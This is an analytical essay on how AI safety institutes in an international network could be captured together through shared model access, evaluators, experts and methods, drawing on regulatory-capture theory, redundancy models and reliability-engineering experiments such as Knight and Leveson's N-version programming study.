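# Correlated capture in networks of AI regulators that share experts and developer access

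## Who regulates advanced AI, and what it means to capture them

Correlated capture is the capture of several regulators through one shared cause, so that if one of them has come to serve the firms it oversees, the others are more likely to have done so too. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments test the most capable AI models through separate national bodies, which now work together in a network. Suppose ten governments test a new model and all ten find it acceptable. If each used its own staff, tests and evidence, their agreement represents close to ten independent opinions. It may represent little more than one if they all queried the same restricted version of the model, ran the same software on it and asked the same few specialists what the results meant.

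Most of these bodies are AI safety institutes, which are government organisations that test advanced AI models but usually have no power to license or forbid them. Several now go by other names.

### The international network

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at a summit in November 2023. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched a network of these institutes at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the network's early history. Italy and Germany had signed the founding document, the Seoul Statement, and appeared to be members. In September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place in the network instead.

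The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. No Chinese body is a member. France also belongs to the European Union, so ten slightly overstates the number of separate jurisdictions. The same ten met in Seoul in the summer of 2026.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024 and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release from the following week, attributes the new name to a shift in focus towards the science of measurement and says the UK would act as Network Coordinator. A coordinator helps shape the shared work but has no authority over the other members.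 According to CSIS, the network had no formal leader in 2024 and made decisions by consensus or let members opt in.

The network's members compare how they test AI models and try to agree on good practice. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the British member, the AI Security Institute, published early in 2026, lists the points of agreement so far: evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider more than one language and culture. The members had not agreed on what evaluators with limited money and time should test first, or on how much of their findings they should share. None of the agreed points sets a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, so the network has no common verdict to give. If ten members each found a model acceptable,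 they would be making ten national judgements using increasingly similar methods.

By the summer the members had finished their first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as advice for third-party evaluators, organisations outside both the developer and the government that test models or audit safety practices. In the document, the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, calls such evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI (NAAIMES, 2026). Governments can reasonably want adoption, but developers want it too, which makes it harder to tell a captured member from one that is following its mandate.

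### Which members are regulators in law

Of the three members that matter most for the largest developers, one is a regulator.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models before their release. It tests them by invitation, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model unless new legislation is passed. Narayan's statement to developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) is likewise a request: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do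 not release the system".

The AI Security Institute has influence through its findings and the people it reports them to. At the end of November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Such advice can influence the government, and a firm could have good reason to want it softened.

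British law may be changing. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and accounts of it differ considerably. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure for understanding how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Elle Smith (2026) opposes the clause in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and interprets it as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Even by Smith's account, the clause was still before Parliament in late October, and in mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described an institute that depends on goodwill.

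The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency. As of February 2026, CAISI's remit was to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That remit does not include the power to block a release. NIST also writes that CAISI works "in close concert with industry" and will advocate for US interests within the network. Both are ordinary for a standards body, but a regulator that described its relations with the firms it oversees this way would attract questions.

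Of the three, only the EU AI Office is a regulator. CSIS compared the members' stated functions in 2024 and found that only the European Union gave its body a regulatory role, which includes investigating breaches of the AI Act. The Act binds developers of general-purpose models that serve the European market, wherever they are headquartered. As adopted in 2024, it allows the European Commission, of which the Office is part, to demand documents, evaluate a model, order its restriction or withdrawal, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine was due to take effect in August 2026.

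The weaker bodies can also be worth capturing, because their work can reach the Office. The AI Act requires the Office to see to codes of practice for developers of the most capable models, and CSIS expected in 2024 that it might draw on the network's work to write them. The CSIS paper also advised the United States to value its membership in the network as a way to shape the safety norms that Europe would apply to American companies. Guidance with no legal force in any of the ten jurisdictions could thus become part of a binding regime, so it makes sense to count every member as a node, whether it has legal power to regulate or only tests and advises.

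### What capture is, and how it happens

The modern theory of capture begins with the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which challenged the usual assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler treated regulation as something an industry can acquire. A firm may want subsidies, a ban on substitutes for its product, control over prices or, above all, barriers to new competitors, and only the state can supply them. Politicians want votes and money, which the industry can offer in return. Each member of the public loses too little from this bargain to have much reason to fight it, while each firm gains enough to organise for it. In Stigler's account, a captured agency need not have started out honest, since the industry may have wanted it from the beginning.

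Later writers widened the idea beyond economic favours. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites, counts as capture any process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form, which includes almost all lobbying. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower test, under which industry must co-opt the regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. The narrower test is more useful here because a company that persuades a regulator of something true has influenced it without capturing it. A regulator that cannot forbid anything is captured when its decisions about which models to test, how thoroughly to test them, and what to publish or tell ministers come to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

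Money is the most familiar route to capture, followed closely by careers, because an official who hopes to work for a firm has a reason not to offend it. The UK institute pays technical staff less than the private sector does, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so many of them could always move to a better-paid job. That prospect can influence them even if no firm makes an improper offer.

The need for information can also lead to capture. *Law Proofing the Future*, which is sceptical of hurried AI legislation, argues that capture is more likely when technology changes fast, firms know more than officials, and resources are concentrated in a few companies. Officials who know they lack expertise look for it, and the people who have it often work for the companies under scrutiny. An institute that cannot compel disclosure similarly depends on the developer for evidence, since it sees only what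 the developer agrees to show. The last route, shared outlook, requires no transaction. Regulators who train, socialise and confer with an industry's engineers may sincerely come to see risk as those engineers do.

The CSIS paper describes safety institutes as free of the financial self-interest that makes some people doubt companies' own safety work. That is a fair point about the first route to capture, but it doesn't rule out the other three. The paper also discloses support from Microsoft, one of the developers at issue. This does not show that its analysis is wrong, but it is a small example of how industry money reaches people who advise on regulators, as well as the regulators themselves.

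The best evidence on which routes matter for AI is still thin. In their 2024 study, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and counted how many raised each channel of industry influence. Agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (influence over researchers and what they study) in 10, and information management in nine. Media capture and cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people they admire, each came up in seven. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and rules that favour some policy goals at the expense of others.

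The counts from these seventeen interviews show how often experts mentioned each channel, not how strong it is. The study also covers only one country, at a time when its safety institute was barely a year old. Still, neither bribes nor job offers are among the six channels mentioned most often. Most of the six affect what officials know, believe or think worth discussing, and that kind of influence spreads easily across borders. Research that a developer has paid for can inform all ten governments at once, while a job offer reaches only one official.

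### Capture and honest error

A network can also fail with nobody captured. The difference is easiest to see in older industries.

The US Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore oil drilling until 2010. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's royalty programmes had accepted gifts from oil companies. A second report, in 2010, described an inspector who carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Both reports describe capture through money and careers, which can be explained without a theory of knowledge.

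Aviation offers a comparison. American and European authorities certified the probes that measure an airliner's speed under icing rules based on mid-twentieth-century measurements of supercooled water droplets. The rules did not cover the ice crystals that aircraft can meet at cruising altitude. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The crew lost control, and all 228 people aboard died. A second authority's approval had added little assurance about ice crystals because both authorities relied on the same understanding of ice in clouds.

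The two kinds of failure can look identical from outside, since in both every regulator wrongly approves. A mistake that suited the industry could be either kind, because a less demanding test is nearly always cheaper to pass. It is more useful to ask whether the mistake would have survived if it had gone against the firms' interests. The gap in the icing rules probably would have, but the oil inspector's conflict of interest would not.

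The remedies differ accordingly. Ethics rules, independent budgets and a waiting period before officials may join the industry all target capture, but none of them would have led regulators to add ice crystals to the certification rules, as new measurements did. Conversely, a second testing method is little help if the people running both methods hope to be hired by the same firm.

With AI, it will often be hard to tell capture from honest error. Suppose a developer gives every institute the same restricted version of a model, and the restriction hides a dangerous ability. The testers report accurately on what they saw, but all of them are wrong. This is honest error if the developer limited access for ordinary security reasons, and capture through information if it did so to avoid a bad result. The testers may have no way to find out which. Honest error can also happen without restricted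 access. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the UK institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Institutes that use those methods could all miss the same danger even if none of them has been captured.

### What the members share

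National bodies have good reasons to pool their resources. According to CSIS, the more established institutes had roughly 20 to 30 staff each in 2024 and annual budgets of around $10 million, with the UK far ahead at about £50 million. Bodies of that size can hardly develop a science of evaluation separately. CSIS also warned that if ten jurisdictions each measured safety in their own way, companies would face an inefficient and often prohibitively expensive burden. But removing the duplication also removes some of the bodies' independence from one another.

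Four kinds of input could correlate the members' judgements. The first is model access, meaning what developers let outsiders test or see. The UK institute's early access stopped for 17 days in 2026 after the White House asked developers to withhold new models. The second is the small set of third-party evaluators that work for both developers and governments. The third is people, along with the donors and employers who pay for their training and research. The fourth is methods. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the UK institute's testing software.

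Supporters of a network argue that many regulators, each with its own laws, budget and politics, are harder for an industry to capture than one. Critics answer that if the regulators depend on the same developer access, evaluators, people and methods, a problem with any one of these can make them all fail, so adding regulators adds little protection.

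## The case that many regulators are harder to capture than one

Until the late 1960s, most scholars of public administration regarded overlap between government agencies as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau disputed this in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, with an argument borrowed from engineering. If a car has two separate braking circuits that each fail once in a hundred uses, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in ten thousand. Unreliable parts can thus make up a reliable system, which is useful for government because nobody knows how to build an agency that never fails. Landau saw much useful duplication in the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and its layers of federal and state government.

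Jonathan Bendor's 1985 book *Parallel Systems* turned Landau's idea into formal models and compared them with the history of transport planning in three American metropolitan areas. Agencies with rival plans had a reason to look for flaws in each other's work. A second agency, unlike a second braking circuit, can therefore criticise the first as well as back it up.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a related case for polycentric governance, in which many centres make decisions and none is in overall charge. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, summarise the main arguments for it, which are that work can begin at several scales at once and that governments can try different policies and learn from the results. Variety also helps to expose capture, because a lenient regulator is easier to recognise when there are others to compare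 it with. If nine institutes report a danger and a tenth reports none, people can ask the tenth to explain the difference.

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren defined a polycentric system as one whose centres are formally independent of each other. They considered whether the centres also function independently an empirical question to settle case by case.

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, which may make influence cheaper to buy. They cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as evidence that no institution is immune. But they also note that powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum, while smaller parties cannot. Ten regulators may cost ten times as much to lobby as one, but that expense is only a minor obstacle for a large AI developer, though a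 serious one for a charity, so it is a weak defence on its own.

### How a second regulator makes collusion costlier

Unlike brake failure, capture is deliberate, so the redundancy argument needs a version in which the firm makes offers and the regulators respond. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) uses such a model to show that splitting the tasks and tools of supervision among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* (2000) includes a simpler model of the same kind, written with Mathieu Meleu.

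In this model, a government pays a monopoly to produce a public good. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm would like to pass for a high-cost one, because the government would then pay it more than it spends. Economists call this excess the firm's information rent. It equals the difference in unit cost multiplied by the quantity the government orders from high-cost firms.

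To reduce the rent, the government appoints a regulator to investigate. If the firm's costs are low, the regulator sometimes finds proof of this, which it can hide but cannot forge. The firm would pay up to its whole rent to keep the proof hidden, but secret payments are awkward, so the regulator benefits from only a fraction *k* of the money. To make an honest report at least as rewarding as silence, the government has to offer the regulator *k* times the rent.

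Suppose the rent is 100, *k* is one half, and the regulator has two independent methods of investigation, each of which finds proof 60 per cent of the time. A bribe is then worth 50 to the regulator, so the reward must be 50 too. At least one method succeeds 84 per cent of the time, so when the firm's costs are low the government expects to pay 42 in rewards.

The government could instead give each method to a different regulator, and each would decide whether to take a bribe without knowing what the other had found. If the other regulator also has proof and reports it, the government learns the truth, the rent disappears and the firm has nothing to share. A regulator's silence is therefore worth 50 to the firm only if the other regulator found nothing, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Its average value is 20, so a reward of 20 is enough to keep each regulator honest. Each collects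 the reward 60 per cent of the time, so the government expects to pay a total of 24 instead of 42.

The same reasoning applies to favours subtler than bribery, which is not the main worry with AI. An institute that tones down a finding helps the developer only if no other institute publishes the same finding.

Laffont also shows that, for a given chance that at least one regulator finds proof, the saving grows as the two regulators' findings become more alike. If they always found the same things, neither could gain by hiding anything, but the second regulator would discover nothing new. Shared evidence can thus protect against capture by discouraging regulators from concealing a danger they have found, but it doesn't prevent honest errors when their evidence doesn't reveal a danger.

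The saving depends on demanding conditions. The regulators must decide whether to collude before they learn each other's findings. Laffont calculates that if they could share their findings first, keeping them honest would cost as much as with a single regulator. They must also not collude with each other, an assumption Laffont calls the "major weakness" of this family of arguments. Two regulators in similar positions can easily trade favours, and if they collude perfectly, they behave as one regulator.

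Laffont and Martimort also assume, as a third condition, that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. Arima (有馬, 2000), in *規制における統合と分離および結託防止メカニズム*, a Japanese paper that builds on their model, explains that a regulator that doesn't know what its counterpart has found must therefore ask for a bribe small enough that the firm would agree to it in any possible situation, whereas a single regulator that knows everything can ask for more. Arima also finds that one regulator can be better than two if the firm's secrets differ in kind, for example if one affects only its costs and the other also affects the public. This happens only when regulators have a better than two-thirds chance of uncovering each secret.

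The United States has long had an arrangement similar to the one in these models. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission and gave it powers over competition that overlapped with the Justice Department's. The public explanation was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, find this unconvincing because a new bureau inside the department would have been a simpler solution. They think it reasonable to see the overlap as a way to limit each regulator's discretion through competition between them. That is a plausible reading of what Congress wanted, but it doesn't show how much capture the second agency prevented.

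### Why the decision rule matters

Suppose there are ten regulators, each with a 0.2 probability of being captured, whatever happens to the other nine. On average, two will be captured. The probability that all ten are captured is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The probability that six or more are captured is about 0.006. The probability that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

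| The network fails if | 1 regulator | 3 regulators | 10 regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| all are captured | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.0000001 |
| a majority are captured | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| at least one is captured | 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.89 |

All three rows describe the same regulators with the same weaknesses. They differ only in the decision rule, which combines the regulators' separate judgements into an outcome.

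The top row applies if any honest regulator can stop a release, or can raise an alarm that others will act on. American merger control works roughly this way. Laffont lists the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties as all having authority to contest a merger, so capturing one of them is not enough. Cihon and colleagues assume the same rule when they write that all of a decentralised system's institutions would have to break at once for it to fail as a central body can.

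Under this rule, having many regulators protects against capture even if each is fairly easy to capture. Ten small agencies might each be easier to capture than one large one. According to Laffont, the economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee concluded that theory alone cannot determine whether local or central government is more prone to capture. With an effective alarm, the answer hardly matters, because ten independent regulators would be safer than a single regulator with a 0.2 probability of capture as long as each of the ten had a probability below 0.85. If a majority decides, the limit falls to about 0.42.

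However, giving every regulator a veto can block safe models, because honest regulators also make mistakes. If ten honest regulators each wrongly rejected 5 per cent of safe models, independently of the others, their vetoes would together block about 40 per cent of safe models.

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out when such strictness is worthwhile, and Laffont gives their result for two decision-makers. If each decision-maker approves a bad project with probability p₁ and rejects a good one with probability p₂, then requiring both to approve passes a bad project with probability p₁² and a good one with probability (1 − p₂)². Requiring only one approval raises these probabilities to p₁(2 − p₁) and 1 − p₂². When both error rates are 0.2, requiring two approvals passes 4 per cent of bad projects and 64 per cent of good ones, while requiring one passes 36 per cent of bad projects and 96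 per cent of good ones.

Which rule is better depends on the stakes. Let ν be the share of projects that are good, W the value of a good one and V the harm from a bad one. Requiring both approvals is better when

(1 − ν) p₁(1 − p₁) V > ν p₂(1 − p₂) W.

If the two error rates are equal and one model in ten is dangerous, the stricter rule is better only if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as a safe release does good. That is easy to believe for the worst outcomes that AI safety institutes test for, such as help with biological weapons, but not for an ordinary flaw. Laffont likewise thinks the stricter rule suits questions that can threaten society, such as public health or security.

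A mistaken alarm does less harm than a mistaken veto, because it leads to a second look instead of a blocked product. Raising an alarm is also closer to what most members of the AI network can do, since only the European Union's member has legal power over releases. But an alarm must reach someone who can act on it. An honest institute can protect others only if it shares its findings, and the members have not agreed on how much to share.

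The bottom row applies if one approval opens every market. The developer then needs approval only from the most lenient regulator, and each added regulator is another chance to find a lenient one. Going from one regulator to ten raises the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.89. Governments write this rule into law when they agree to accept one another's approvals, as they have in several industries.

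With AI, the rule can also arise without any agreement. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in one country, people everywhere can copy them. Approval in the most lenient country then exposes the other nine to whatever the model can do, even if all nine refused to approve the model. The danger is smaller for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because each government can at least try to restrict access from its territory.

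Forum shopping means choosing the most favourable venue. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries resisted a UN trade body's efforts to deal with intellectual property, and moved the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. The United States led most of the successful moves of this kind. Cihon and colleagues also noticed that leading AI firms had joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give UN forums the same priority.

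Weaker parties can sometimes use forum shopping too. Campaigners frustrated with slow arms talks took the landmine ban to a new forum and got a treaty. Cihon and colleagues therefore leave open whether forum shopping helps or harms governance overall. It seems clearer that it makes capture easier, because it works best for the most powerful parties and regulated firms have a lot of power.

### Whether extra checkers reduce each one's effort

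The figures so far assume that a regulator works as hard in a group of ten as it would alone. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier theories of redundancy took agencies' behaviour as given. In Ting's model, a political leader decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and each agency has its own policy preferences and chooses its own effort. Extra agencies can help the leader when none of the agencies shares the leader's aims. They help less when even one does, because that agency may do less if it expects others to do the work, and several agencies can then perform worse than one.

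The volunteer's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how bad this can get. Suppose every regulator is well-meaning and benefits if anyone tests a model thoroughly, and that the benefit to each is five times the cost of the test. A lone regulator always runs the test. With two regulators that cannot coordinate, each has some reason to wait for the other. In equilibrium, each skips the test with probability 0.2, so the model goes untested 4 per cent of the time. With ten, each skips with probability 0.84, and the model goes untested about 17 per cent of the time.

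Real institutes can avoid that outcome by talking to each other and agreeing which of them will test each model. But if the other nine rely on that institute's results, ten regulators have again produced one opinion. This would be a sensible way for an institute with 20 or 30 staff to save effort, so it is a more likely problem than laziness.

Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* examines similar dangers at nuclear facilities, where the obvious response to a threat is to add guards. Guards may become less watchful if they think others are watching. Managers who feel better protected may also take more risks, which uses up the extra safety. And each additional guard might help the thieves, a risk that follows the pattern in the bottom row of the table. The danger of managers taking more risks has a close parallel in AI. A government that would hesitate to accept a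 model after one test may accept it readily after hearing that ten institutes looked at it, even if nine of them barely did.

Several regulators can catch more dangers than one even if each is less diligent. Suppose one diligent regulator misses 10 per cent of dangers, and any member of a network can raise the alarm alone. Two independent regulators then do better than the single one if each misses less than about 32 per cent, and ten do better if each misses less than about 79 per cent. Large networks can therefore tolerate a good deal of slack, as long as their members overlook different things.

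Dividing regulation among several bodies can also increase effort if each body has its own job. Laffont describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which officials search for evidence for and against a project and their pay depends on the final decision. An official who has found evidence on one side has no incentive to look for evidence on the other, because it would undo the result that earns the reward. If each side is assigned to a different official, both keep looking. A network of AI regulators could apply this by making one member responsible for finding dangers in an AI model and another for checking whether the alleged dangers are real. Ten members with the same general instruction to evaluate the AI model would get less of this benefit.

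### The independence assumption

The favourable figures in the table depend on the assumption that captures are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one regulator has been captured does not change the 0.2 probability that any other has been captured. Raising 0.2 to the tenth power is correct only if this holds.

Firms have reasons to make this assumption false. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, DeChiara and Schwarz (2023) point out that a firm can gain a lot by openly hiring an official who treated it kindly, because the appointment shows future regulators that leniency is rewarded. A bribe can't serve this purpose because it has to stay secret. Their argument is about successive regulators, but officials in ten countries can all read about the same appointment. In the extreme case, where a single cause captures either all ten regulators or none, the probability that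 all ten are captured is 0.2, the same as for one regulator.

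## Why nominally independent checks fail together

Most real networks will fall between two extremes, one where the ten regulators are captured independently and one where a single cause captures all ten or none. Reliability engineers have studied such partly dependent failures since the 1970s, because backup equipment kept failing along with the equipment it was supposed to back up. They use the terms common-mode failure and common-cause failure for cases where a single cause makes several nominally separate checks fail.

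Suppose a nuclear plant has four cooling pumps and needs only one of them. All four are extremely unlikely to break down at the same time for unrelated reasons. But if the pumps share a room, one flood can stop them all. If the same technician adjusted them all, one wrong setting can do the same. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures like these contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

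### A shared cause among ten regulators

The simplest way to quantify this is the β-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in 1975. It attributes a fraction β of each component's probability of failure, Q, to a cause shared by the whole group, and the rest to faults in that component alone. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software vendor's manual, explains that the model assumes the shared cause always disables every component and ignores the chance that they all fail separately. The probability that the whole group fails is then βQ, however many components it has.

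The ten regulators from the earlier example each had a 0.2 probability of being captured. Keep that figure, but suppose that a shared cause captures all ten with probability 0.05. All ten might depend on the same outside evaluator, for instance, and the evaluator might come to serve the developers. β is then 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. Each regulator can also be captured for reasons of its own, with probability q. For its total risk to stay at 0.2, q must satisfy

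1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − q) = 0.2,

which makes q about 0.158. The probability that all ten are captured is

0.05 + 0.95 × q¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The second term is only about nine in a billion, so nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. The probability was about one in ten million when the captures were independent, and it is now about 490,000 times higher, although no regulator has become easier to capture. A hundred regulators would do no better, because the same cause would capture them all.

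| The network of ten fails if | Independent captures | Shared cause (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| all are captured | 0.0000001 | 0.05 |
| a majority are captured | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| at least one is captured | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The bottom row improves slightly because captures now tend to happen together, which leaves more occasions when no regulator is captured. Most of the damage is in the top row, where one honest regulator is enough to stop a release or raise the alarm, and where having many regulators seemed to help most.

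The β of 0.25 is illustrative, not an estimate. Engineers often use values between 0.01 and 0.1 for hardware. Even with a β of 0.01, the probability that all ten regulators are captured would be 0.002, about 20,000 times what it would be if captures were independent. A small shared cause has such a large effect because ten independent captures are so unlikely.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the shared cause reaches every regulator. American nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed models, with separate parameters for causes that disable two components, three components and so on. If the shared cause reaches only nine of the ten regulators and the last has an unrelated 0.2 risk of capture, the probability that all ten are captured falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If it reaches only six, and the other four each have that 0.2 risk independently of it and of one another, the probability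 is about 0.00008. A few regulators outside the shared arrangement can therefore reduce the risk more than dozens inside it, provided that one honest regulator is enough. They help much less if a majority decides, because the six are already a majority.

### Correlation and the effective number of checks

Correlation measures how much more often two regulators are captured together than they would be by chance. It is 0 if the captures are unrelated and 1 if the two are always captured together or not at all. For two regulators that each have probability p of capture, the correlation ρ is

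ρ = (P(both captured) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

In the shared-cause example, P(both captured) is 0.05 + 0.95q², or about 0.074, while p² is 0.04. Dividing the difference by 0.16 gives a correlation of about 0.21.

This can be converted into an effective number of checks, which is the number of fully independent checks whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated ones. Suppose n regulators each estimate how dangerous a model is, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance of the sum, and the average has variance

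(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent regulators gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten regulators with a correlation of ρ = 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent regulators. A hundred with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 4.6, and no number of them could exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.8.

The formula is useful for judging how much confidence to place in an averaged opinion, but it is a poor guide to the chance that every regulator fails. The probability that 3.5 independent regulators would all be captured is 0.2^3.5, or about 0.004. The true probability in the example is 0.05, around 13 times higher.

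A correction factor can't repair the formula either, because networks with the same correlation can have very different risks of total failure. For example, regulators' failures might be correlated because the political climate varies, and a climate friendly to industry makes every regulator somewhat easier to capture, though no single event captures them all. If the probability of capture follows a beta distribution (a smooth curve, unrelated to the β-factor) with an average of 0.2, and varies just enough to give a pairwise correlation of 0.21, the probability that all ten regulators are captured is about 0.002. With a hundred regulators, it falls to about three in a million, while in the shared-cause network it stays at 0.05. Anyone assessing a network therefore needs to know whether a single event could disable all of it, which can't be determined from pairwise correlation alone.

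### Twenty-seven programs for the same problem

Researchers have run computer programs through a million trials to see how often they fail together, which nobody can do with regulators. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The method is expensive, so for decades it interested mainly the builders of safety-critical systems. Cheap AI-written code has recently led people to experiment with it again, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

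The method's promise depended on separately written programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program that examines radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

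Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all 27 was 0.0007. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs.

The discrepancy is much larger for bigger groups. If failures were independent, three or more programs would probably never have failed together in the million tests. They did so 704 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Assuming independence therefore underestimated joint failures tenfold for two or more programs and more than a thousandfold for three or more.

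About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. The programs had to determine, for example, whether three points lay on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction (an angle of zero degrees) or in opposite directions (180 degrees). More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification wasn't to blame, and the students hadn't copied from one another. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

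Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped develop N-version programming, and several former students argued that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and not the method itself. They objected that the programmers were students completing a class project, the problem was small, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA study in which six teams used six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

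In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes, and a vote fails either way. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also thought its programs were too similar to show much about diversity, because its 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms. The UCLA system compared intermediate results as well as final answers, so every program had to calculate the same quantities in the same order. Regulators who agree on a common test protocol face a similar trade-off, because the protocol makes their results easier to compare but gives them fewer chances to notice different things.

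The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The objection about students and small programs is stronger, because these experiments could not show how often large teams of professionals would fail together. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged this in 1986, when they limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

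They also never concluded that extra versions were useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point to a result that is often left out. On average, systems that took a majority vote among three of the 27 programs were about ten times more reliable than single programs. The reply gives the average failure rate of these systems as 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for one program. Independence would have given roughly 0.000001, so the gain was real but far smaller than the theory had predicted. It was also only an average, and some three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs.

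### Why working separately is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published the year before, had already explained how programmers working in isolation could write programs that fail on the same inputs. Its model assumes a large population of programmers who could have written a given program, and θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that would fail on input x. This proportion is close to zero for easy inputs and much higher for hard ones.

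Pick two programs at random from this population. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², exactly as independence requires. But users don't know in advance which input will come up, so the probability has to be averaged over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is the probability under independence. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Independence therefore fails whenever difficulty varies, even if the programmers never communicate and share no teachers, tools or books.

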